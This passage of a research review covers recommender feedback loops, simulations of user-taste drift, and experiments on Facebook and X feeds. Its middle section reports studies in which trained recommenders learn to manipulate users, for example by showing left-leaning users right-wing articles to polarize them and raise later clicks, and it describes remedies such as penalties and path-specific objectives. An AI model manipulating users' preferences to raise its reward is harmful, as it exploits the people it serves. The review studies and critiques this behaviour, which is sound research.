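Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the loss is mathematically well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, retraining converges to a stable model, and stable and optimal models lie close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that without these conditions stable models can be far from optimal, and they give methods for finding the optimum directly.

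Feeds fit this framework loosely. Kalimeris and colleagues note that many real recommenders don't meet its requirements. The framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone uses it, but a person who has spent a year with a feed may react to it differently from a newcomer.

### Variety for one person and across everyone

Recommenders can also make what people consume more alike without changing their tastes. This is different from narrowing what each person consumes, though the two are easily confused. Suppose ten listeners each play only one obscure genre, and no two share a genre. If a recommender introduces all ten to the same five hit artists, each person's listening becomes more varied while the group's becomes more uniform.

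Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that had data on how much each user would enjoy each item. To measure how similar users' choices were, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or one third.

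When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the effect then faded. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, all four kinds pushed users' choices closer together than the ideal one did, without making users any better off. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's.

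This result depends on how users are paired. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced the simulation for *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first paired users by their true tastes. Chaney and colleagues had paired them by the recommender's estimates of those tastes, a difference of one line of code. With users paired by true tastes, two of the four recommenders made them less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable, but the recommender's estimates come from users' past choices, so pairing by them may select people whose choices already overlap. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random and again found them more alike than under the ideal recommender. That result is stronger because random pairing doesn't rely on the recommender's estimates.

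The term "filter bubble" is ambiguous in simulations too. Winecoff and colleagues cite one by Aridor and co-authors in which recommendations kept each user's choices from narrowing but made users more similar to one another.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tried to separate the two effects using purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices under eight recommenders. They retrained the recommenders every month, at first on all the data so far and later on only the most recent year. They varied how often users followed a recommendation, from never to always, and measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few.

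At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who had followed more recommendations were listening to more varied music. On Amazon, individual customers' purchases became slightly more varied, but purchases across all customers became more concentrated. Under one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when users never followed recommendations to 0.95 when they always did. When users followed 80% of these recommendations rather than 20%, coffee purchases were 36% higher and electrical outlet purchases were 86% lower.

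But when the researchers followed the same simulated users over time, each person's variety fell month after month, however often they took recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume, and that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion. Calling the gain an illusion goes too far, since users who followed more recommendations did end up with more variety than those who followed fewer. The claim that the feedback loop narrows consumption has a bigger problem, because variety also fell among users who never followed a recommendation. When simulated users chose for themselves, they picked from a list drawn 40% from generally popular items and 40% from items they had often chosen before, which encourages repetition with or without a recommender. The evidence that recommendations concentrated Amazon purchases is better, because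 there the outcome changed with how often people followed them.

### Live rankings with human participants

Simulated users behave as programmed, so experiments with people are a useful check. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site where participants' clicks changed what later participants saw. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), American participants stated their position on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. They then chose one of ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, and reported whether they would like or share it.

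In the first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get a click as the bottom one. People favoured articles that matched their own views. Those with views at either extreme also reacted more, liking or sharing about half of what they read, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

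The second experiment, with 1,534 people, updated the rankings as participants used them. A neutral rule gave everyone the same ranking and counted each click as one point. The other rule gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants separate rankings and added 100 points for a like or share. The researchers ran each rule three times on each topic, which produced 24 rankings with about 253 choices in each.

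Under the second rule, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist articles dropped from an average rank of 2.4 under the neutral rule to 5.5 in right-leaning participants' rankings under the second rule, while extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist participants' choices didn't change significantly. Overall, people chose more extreme articles on all four topics, though the difference for climate change was not statistically significant. The gap between what the left and the right chose widened on every topic except gender.

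The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of personalised rankings from that of rewarding likes and shares. Simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that personalisation did more to widen the gap. A weight of 100 is also extreme. There were only three rankings per topic and rule, so the statistical tests had to treat individual clicks, or short runs of them, as separate observations, even though each click affected later ones.

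Still, this is the best evidence here that the loop works on real people, even without any change in their tastes. Each participant chose only once per topic. The people with the strongest views moved articles up the list, and others then clicked on them partly because they were near the top. Simulated users with fixed tastes, based on the first experiment, reproduced the differences between topics and rules with a correlation of 0.88. The experiment therefore supports the fixed-taste version of the loop but does not test whether tastes drift.

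### Users who hold back

Most of these models assume that people take whatever the feed offers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, ask what happens if users know that content influences them and sometimes refuse to click. A user has an opinion x between −1 and 1 and an original, or innate, opinion x₀. After clicking on a recommendation u, the user's next opinion is

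α x₀ + β x + (1 − α − β) u,

a weighted average of the innate opinion, the current one and the recommendation. After declining to click, the user averages only the first two, in the ratio α to β.

In an example with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, a user starts out firmly against some policy, at −1, and the feed recommends only articles in favour, at +1. If the user always clicks, the opinion settles at 0. If the user clicks less and less and eventually stops, it returns to −1. If the user cuts back only while the opinion is more than a chosen distance, say 0.3, from where it began, the user can keep reading some of the articles and end up no higher than −0.7.

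The recovery depends on α, the pull of the innate opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify it with psychological research on how people return to a baseline after a temporary change, and they assume that α is at least as large as β. If α were zero, an opinion would stay where it was when the user stopped clicking. Dean and Morgenstern's rule has no baseline, so a user who left after ten rounds would keep the new taste. Holding back prevents further drift under both rules, but it reverses past drift only if people have a baseline to return to.

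The proofs also keep the recommendation fixed, while a real feed would learn from the missing clicks. In the two-topic example, a user who deliberately clicked less on A as it filled the feed would produce the same records as a bored user, and A's share would again settle at 75% if the response were equally strong. Clicking less would then limit A's share of the feed as well as the user's own exposure to it. Knowing when to start may be harder, because the third user's strategy requires comparing a current opinion with the original one, and someone who has drifted gradually may not remember having held a different opinion.

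## Would a system that plans ahead learn to change its users?

Most of the recommenders described so far are optimized only for a user's next reaction, so any change they cause in the user's tastes is a by-product. A system that plans ahead could increase its reward by changing those tastes, because its reward includes later clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized this concern in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

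A long-horizon system's reward depends on how users will react in the future, which depends on what they will like by then. What the system shows now affects those tastes, so if some tastes bring in more reactions than others, the system can raise its reward by moving users towards them. To learn this, it only has to detect that certain feeds tend to come before more clicks. It can do so without a concept of taste or any intention to manipulate users.

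Platform owners choose how far into the future a system's rewards are counted, and clicks clearly depend on users' tastes. The weak point in the argument that a system would learn to change its users is the claim that a feed can shift tastes far enough, and predictably enough, to increase the system's total reward.

### A two-evening example

Suppose a feed shows a user ten videos on each of two evenings, and each evening's videos are all on one topic. At first, the user clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 40% of true-crime videos. An evening of cooking doesn't change these rates, but an evening of true crime raises the user's click rate on true crime to 70%.

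| First evening | Second evening | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Cooking | True crime | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| True crime | Cooking | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| True crime | True crime | 4 + 7 = 11 |

A myopic system shows cooking on the first evening, because cooking gets 5 clicks and true crime gets 4, and does the same on the second. The user's tastes stay the same. A long-horizon system shows true crime both times, giving up one click on the first evening to gain two on the second.

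Changing a user's taste raises the total only if the change is large enough. If the click rate on true crime had risen to only 55%, the total would have been 9.5, less than the 10 from cooking. The break-even rate is 60% over two evenings but only about 51% over ten, so with a longer horizon, smaller changes in taste can raise the total. In practice, engineers usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Recommending true crime then gives the higher total if 4 + 7γ is more than 5 + 5γ, which happens when γ is above one half. A myopic system has a γ of zero.

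### Short-sighted systems under selection

Keeping a system myopic may not be enough to stop it from learning to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learning method would pick up that behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way. In the example above, the incentive to show true crime is present, but a short horizon hides it. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive even if the reward stayed the same.

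One experiment tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own past self, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but earns it a full point in the next round, so a program trained only on the current round should always defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the programs often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from its current round. One reason is that the selection step could favour copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

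Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would pick. Putting an article on top raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article visited more often. When the simulation selected among 20 copies of the network every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. One type of user typically made up the whole audience within a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, however, selection was associated with larger changes in interests only when accuracy was above 60%, and with smaller changes when it was below that.

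The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection can increase it. Platforms also apply selection when they run live tests to choose between versions of a feed. A version that happened to shift its users' tastes in a profitable direction could win such a test, even if its model predicted only the next click. This selection is probably much weaker than in the simulation, since a company compares only a few versions over weeks.

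Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy between separate groups of users so that it doesn't benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the game but failed on the simulated news site.

### A planner with political articles

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that plans ahead by design. They define user tampering as a recommender changing someone's opinions as part of a strategy to get more engagement later. Their simulated recommender showed a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. It tracked how many articles it had shown from each source and how many clicks they got, but had no direct information about the user's opinions.

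There were five users, from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also programmed in a backlash, loosely based on research on social media users. Whenever a left-wing user received a right-wing article, that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles tended to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist didn't change.

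The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, though they clicked on few of them, and mostly left-wing articles for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user mostly centrist articles. It treated users who were not in its training in much the same way.

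A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones would lose about 0.3 clicks per article, or 2.1 in all. If those seven articles pushed the click rate up to the limit, each of the 15 left-wing articles in the second half would gain 0.35 clicks, or 5.25 in all.

Yet a much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that deliberate tampering added little to the reward, though the comparison is imperfect because about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side and polarised the user a bit anyway.

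The two simulations make opposite assumptions about people. Users come to like what they see in the news simulation, and they recoil from opposing articles in this one. Learning methods exploited both rules, so the incentive argument doesn't depend on a particular theory of how tastes change. It does require tastes to change in some regular way that the system can learn.

### Predicting a shift before it happens

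*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender would affect its users before they release it. The paper's simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle. Users start out near 130 degrees and drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to serve well. In some parts of the circle, users choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy. A long-horizon system, trained with reinforcement learning over ten steps, moved users' tastes into one region far from where they began. A myopic system moved their tastes in the same direction, but less far.

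The proposed remedy starts from logs of what earlier feeds showed and what users chose. A neural network estimates a user's current tastes from their history. To predict choices from these tastes, the researchers assume that choices follow the Luce rule, adjusted for how common each item is in the feed. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the logs. Nobody has to specify how tastes change, because the network learns this from how choices change over time.

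To forecast the effect of a recommender that no real person has used, the researchers have it produce a feed for a simulated user. They then draw the user's choice from the network's prediction, add the feed and the choice to the user's history, and repeat. Averaging over many runs gives the expected path of people's tastes under that recommender.

The forecast then needs a standard of comparison. Carroll and colleagues define "safe" shifts, meaning paths of taste that they are willing to trust, and measure a recommender's distance from them as

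D = Σ E[x(t) · u(t) − x(t) · u_safe(t)],

where x(t) is the item chosen at time t, u(t) is the user's taste under the recommender, u_safe(t) is the taste the same user would have had on the safe path, and the dot product measures how much the user values the item. Suppose a user's taste has moved from 130 to 270 degrees and the user picks an item at exactly 270. With arrows of length one, the item is worth 1 to the user now, but it would have been worth −0.77 to the same user at 130 degrees. That single choice adds 1.77 to the distance.

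They used two safe paths. One keeps tastes as they were at the start, and the other follows the tastes that users would develop under a feed of random items. Training with the penalty then maximises

E[r(u) + ν₁ r(u_start) + ν₂ r(u_random)],

where r is the value of the chosen items, judged by each of the three sets of tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Items that appeal only to the changed user now earn less than items that would also have appealed to the user on the safe paths. The researchers set all three terms to equal weight and got these results:

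| System | Value by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but with items that its users would on average have slightly disliked before it changed their preferences. With the penalty, it chose items they would on average have liked, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but it would wipe out everything a company had gained by adopting planning to raise engagement. The penalised systems would be expected to do well in the last two columns, since they were trained on those measures.

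These figures come from training and testing on the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on a network trained on its logs. When the researchers used such a network, the penalty still worked and the network still ranked the systems correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm from the unpenalised long-horizon system. Judged by users' tastes under a random feed, the network's estimate for that system was +1.48, while the true figure was −1.83. This is probably because the system shifted users' tastes in ways that the logs barely covered, where forecasts matter most.

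### Which baseline is safe?

Choosing a baseline is a value judgement. Comparing people with their starting tastes treats every change as suspect, including when a listener discovers a new favourite album. It also assumes that the starting tastes deserve protection, though earlier feeds may have shaped them.

With a random feed as the baseline, which changes in taste count as natural depends on the platform's catalogue. If gambling clips made up half of the videos, a growing taste for gambling would count as natural. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who had access to all content and full control over how their own tastes developed. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers use random feeds instead. With another baseline, such as a chronological feed, different changes would count as natural. They can use click data to measure how far a feed moves people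 from a baseline, but not to decide which baseline is right. Click data also can't settle which values are right for ν₁ and ν₂, which determine how much engagement an owner gives up to avoid a shift.

### Taking away the credit

A penalty gives the system a reason to keep tastes close to the baseline, which is itself a kind of influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive to influence tastes in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which a system can have an incentive to control a user's tastes only if a path runs from its action through those tastes to its reward. Their method cuts this path during training by calculating the reward as if tastes had developed under some default, regardless of what the system actually showed.

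If the user's current tastes are the default in the two-evening example, the second evening of true crime counts for 4 clicks instead of 7, because the method ignores the rise that the first evening caused. The true-crime plan scores 8 and cooking scores 10, so the planner shows cooking, however much true crime would raise the click rate. With a penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh the protection for starting tastes. With one equally weighted term for those tastes, cooking wins by 20 to 19, but if an evening of true crime raised the click rate to 85%, true crime would win by 20.5 to 20.

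Under this approach, the system still adapts when the user's tastes change. If a friend got the user interested in true crime, the next calculation would start from the new click rate, and the system would show more true crime. The drawback is that the system also adapts to changes it caused by accident. If it showed a few true-crime videos at random and the user came to like them, it would take the new taste as given and show more of them.

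Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. All three defaults they tried slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that picked at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers conclude that removing an incentive is safe only if tastes are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet arguments from many sides, but warn that the posts that most interest someone might also be the ones that radicalise them.

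The method also needs a baseline and a model of how users' tastes would have developed under it. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if this model lags behind a user's actual tastes, someone who becomes interested in politics unprompted will keep seeing hardly any political content.

### Would real systems find the strategy?

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance that users would change and how. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The simulations therefore show that learning methods can find a strategy for changing users if one exists, but do not show that one exists on YouTube or TikTok. Real users are also influenced by many other things, and a change that takes months may be too faint for a system to connect with what it showed them.

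A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. The myopic system shifted tastes in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, as simpler ones did in the models of drifting taste. Planning might help users in some cases. *RecoMind* (2025), an industry paper, notes that optimising for immediate reactions can make a feed repetitive and narrow. A system that counted later visits could score better by varying the feed before people got bored.

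Even a system with both the incentive and the ability to change its users' preferences may earn its reward in some other way. In a 2021 forum thread, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a commenter called reallyeli suggested setting aside what a model intends and asking why training selected it. The question is then whether training would have produced a different model if extreme political posts didn't make people more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar test to define actual tampering. A system tampers if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. The definition is clear, but nobody can run the training in that world outside a simulation.

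Lasting changes in a feed can also occur without any change in users' tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers what happens after a platform temporarily shows more of some category. If the recommender had rarely shown that category before, it had little chance to learn who liked it. The campaign produces that information, so both the feed and engagement can stay changed afterwards. In the two-evening example, a system that lost a click on true crime and later gained two might have discovered an interest the user already had.

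### What companies have published

YouTube and Facebook both described long-horizon systems in the late 2010s. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested one called SlateQ on YouTube's homepage. SlateQ calculates the long-term value of a set of recommendations from the values of the individual items. If a user has a 60% chance of picking a video that leads to 10 more minutes of viewing and a 40% chance of picking one that leads to 20, the pair is worth 14 minutes. In the live test, SlateQ significantly increased engagement compared with a system that ignored long-term effects. Ie and colleagues aimed to maximise engagement within a session, and warned that very long horizons, such as a customer's lifetime, are often a problem for reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, SlateQ also assumes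 that only the items a user selects affect what happens next. It therefore could not detect any changes in users caused by items they scrolled past.

Facebook used reinforcement learning for push notifications. In *Horizon*, Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) report that models trained with their software outperformed and replaced earlier systems at the company. The notification model at first performed as well as the old system, then did better as it retrained each day on data it had generated. Engineers set its reward as a weighted sum of measurements, much like a feed's ranking formula. Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a task suits reinforcement learning by looking for a recorded feature that the system's actions influence and that also predicts the reward. The incentive argument relies on the same kind of path from actions to reward, although the feature could be as harmless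 as the number of notifications a person has received that day.

More recent systems vary in how far ahead they look:

- *RecoMind* plans within a single session and improved measures of what users did in that session. The paper presents this as a step towards optimising for the longer term.
- Pinterest ranked posts partly by the chance that a user would save them and come back to them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, in which clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.
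- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) has the longest horizon of the three, since it aims to raise the value of a user's interactions with a particular author over their whole relationship.

De Pasquale and colleagues' description of reinforcement learning for recommenders as largely experimental therefore understates what companies have done. But short-term prediction is still common in the industry, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). One technical reason is that companies mostly train reinforcement learning systems on logs from an older recommender, which introduces exposure bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst items most often. A new system trained on those logs without correction settled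 on mid-value items. The standard correction, which weights each logged choice by how much more likely the new system is to make it than the old one, led the new system to the best item.

These weights multiply over a sequence of choices, as in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026). If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the sequence gets a weight of 1,024. If it is half as likely, the weight is about a thousandth. A few unusual sequences can then dominate the estimate, and the problem gets worse with every added step. A strategy that took months to change someone's tastes would be very hard to learn this way.

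*Impatient Bandits* describes the clearest published case of a recommender designed to influence later behaviour, an earlier model by Maystre and co-authors. The model is based on the hypothesis that good recommendations help people form recurring listening habits with particular items. One part predicts whether a listener will try an item, and another predicts how strong the habit will become. The designers openly chose this goal, so the system didn't discover it as a hidden way to increase its reward. Many listeners would probably welcome a new habit, and it could form without any change in their underlying tastes.

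No public evidence shows that a deployed feed has learned to manipulate its users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the later company papers don't measure it either. They report engagement, such as clicks and return visits, which would rise whether a system had found better matches for existing tastes or changed those tastes. A company could learn more by assigning users at random to a myopic or a long-horizon feed for several months, and then showing both groups the same random selection of items. A difference in their reactions would be evidence of a preference shift. To find out whether the system had learned to cause the shift, engineers could retrain it without giving it credit for influencing tastes and see whether its recommendations changed.

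## Do real feeds change what people think and whom they follow?

Several research teams have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveyed them about politics. Random choice matters because people who see many partisan posts often already held partisan views. If users are assigned to feeds at random and the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed must have caused the difference. These experiments mostly measured political opinions, and only some also recorded what people reacted to or whom they followed.

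### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

The largest experiments came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

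Three of the experiments changed Facebook feeds from 24 September to 23 December. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and co-authors gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Another experiment removed all reshared posts. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 users. In about half of these users' feeds, they moved everything from friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software predicted shared the user's politics further down.

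| Feed | Posts seen from like-minded sources | Posts seen from sources on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's usual feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Only the last change altered the political mix much. On a typical day, those users saw 51 fewer posts from like-minded sources, but only about 16 more from sources on the other side. Most of the other posts that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning.

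The chronological feed had larger effects on other kinds of content. Iyer reports that it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil posts by almost half. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommendation algorithms. Removing reshares reduced political news in people's feeds and may have left participants knowing slightly less about current events.

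None of the three changes significantly affected people's positions on political issues or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight attitudes and could rule out a change of 0.12 standard deviations or more in any of them. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of opinion.

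### What six weeks can show

On average, people answered the surveys after about six weeks on the changed feed. The experiments could detect changes in affective polarization of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. That is very precise for a survey, but it could still miss slow changes. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. If Facebook caused all of a rise at that pace, its effect over six weeks would be 0.003 standard deviations. Facebook can't have caused the whole rise, which began decades before the company existed, but an effect far too small for these experiments to detect could still add up to a lot over ten years.

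Political posts also made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. People hear about politics in many other places, so even a large change to the feed was a modest change to everything they heard about the election.

Facebook's usual feed, the baseline in the chronological-feed experiment, also changed partway through the study. Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the usual feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had lowered the usual feed's figure by 24% throughout, the gap without them would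 have been only about 22%.

The true correction is probably smaller. The emergency changes overlapped with only part of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Still, for part of the experiment, the chronological feed was compared with an algorithm that showed less content from untrustworthy sources than usual, so the results may not hold for Facebook in an ordinary month.

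### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments only removed or weakened the usual algorithm. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. They didn't need the company's help, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed.

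Before the study, 76% of the participants (3,759 people) used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% (1,206 people) used the chronological one. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, comparing the people in each who switched feeds with those who kept the feed they started on.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For opinions, a positive number means a move in a conservative direction.

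| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off were statistically significant, but all the effects of switching it on were, except the last. For example, about 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These changes are modest, but seven weeks is a short time for views about a war to change.

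The result is mostly consistent with the Facebook experiments. On both platforms, removing the algorithm did not change opinions, and the estimate for X is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12. Affective polarization did not change on either platform. The new finding is the effect of switching the algorithm on, which the Facebook experiments did not test.

To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The algorithm therefore favoured conservative posts in relative terms, although participants still saw almost twice as many liberal ones. The share of posts by political activists was 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic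 one, while the share by news organisations dropped from 26.7% to 11.3%.

Some tilt of this kind predates Elon Musk's ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) drew on an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. The experiment measured how widely posts were seen and included no survey of users' opinions.

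Only Republicans and independents seemed to change their opinions, even though the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats. That share rose from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats. Perhaps people are easier to persuade of things they already half believe. The sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably, so this pattern is only suggestive.

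### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it introduced people to new accounts. A user on the algorithmic feed sees posts by strangers, follows some of them, and keeps seeing their posts after switching to the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off stops new suggestions but doesn't undo those follows. If so, an experiment that switches the algorithm off would find no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's opinions earlier.

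The researchers had permission to look up whom 2,387 participants followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who didn't. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets didn't change significantly. The researchers also found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched would now contain about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't.

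This is the feedback loop from the earlier sections, with the list of followed accounts preserving the effects of past recommendations. However, the samples are small. The 11.7% and 8% come from 556 people, so the difference amounts to about ten extra people following a conservative account. Only 599 participants ran the browser extension at the end of the study, and most of them had probably started on the algorithmic feed.

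Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that its effects last rests on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for demographics didn't remove the difference in results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the surveys didn't cover, such as how much they like to control what they read. And since the algorithmic feed is the default, many chronological-feed users had probably tried it and rejected it, which makes them an unusual group for studying a newcomer's first weeks with the algorithm.

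Experiments in which people leave a platform partly test this explanation, because leaving also cuts off the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization, though feelings towards the parties didn't change significantly. In another, part of the Meta partnership, some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both experiments fit the explanation but can't confirm it, because leaving a platform changes so much else about a person's day.

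In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the X experiment complements the Meta experiments. He thinks the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which on X in 2023 was more conservative content, and that the same design could push opinion in another direction elsewhere. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the tilt came from users' reactions or from choices by X.

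### Moving hostile posts up or down

An algorithm's overall effect may be small because it promotes many kinds of posts at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of one kind, posts that express hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The study used a language model to check each political post for eight such attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

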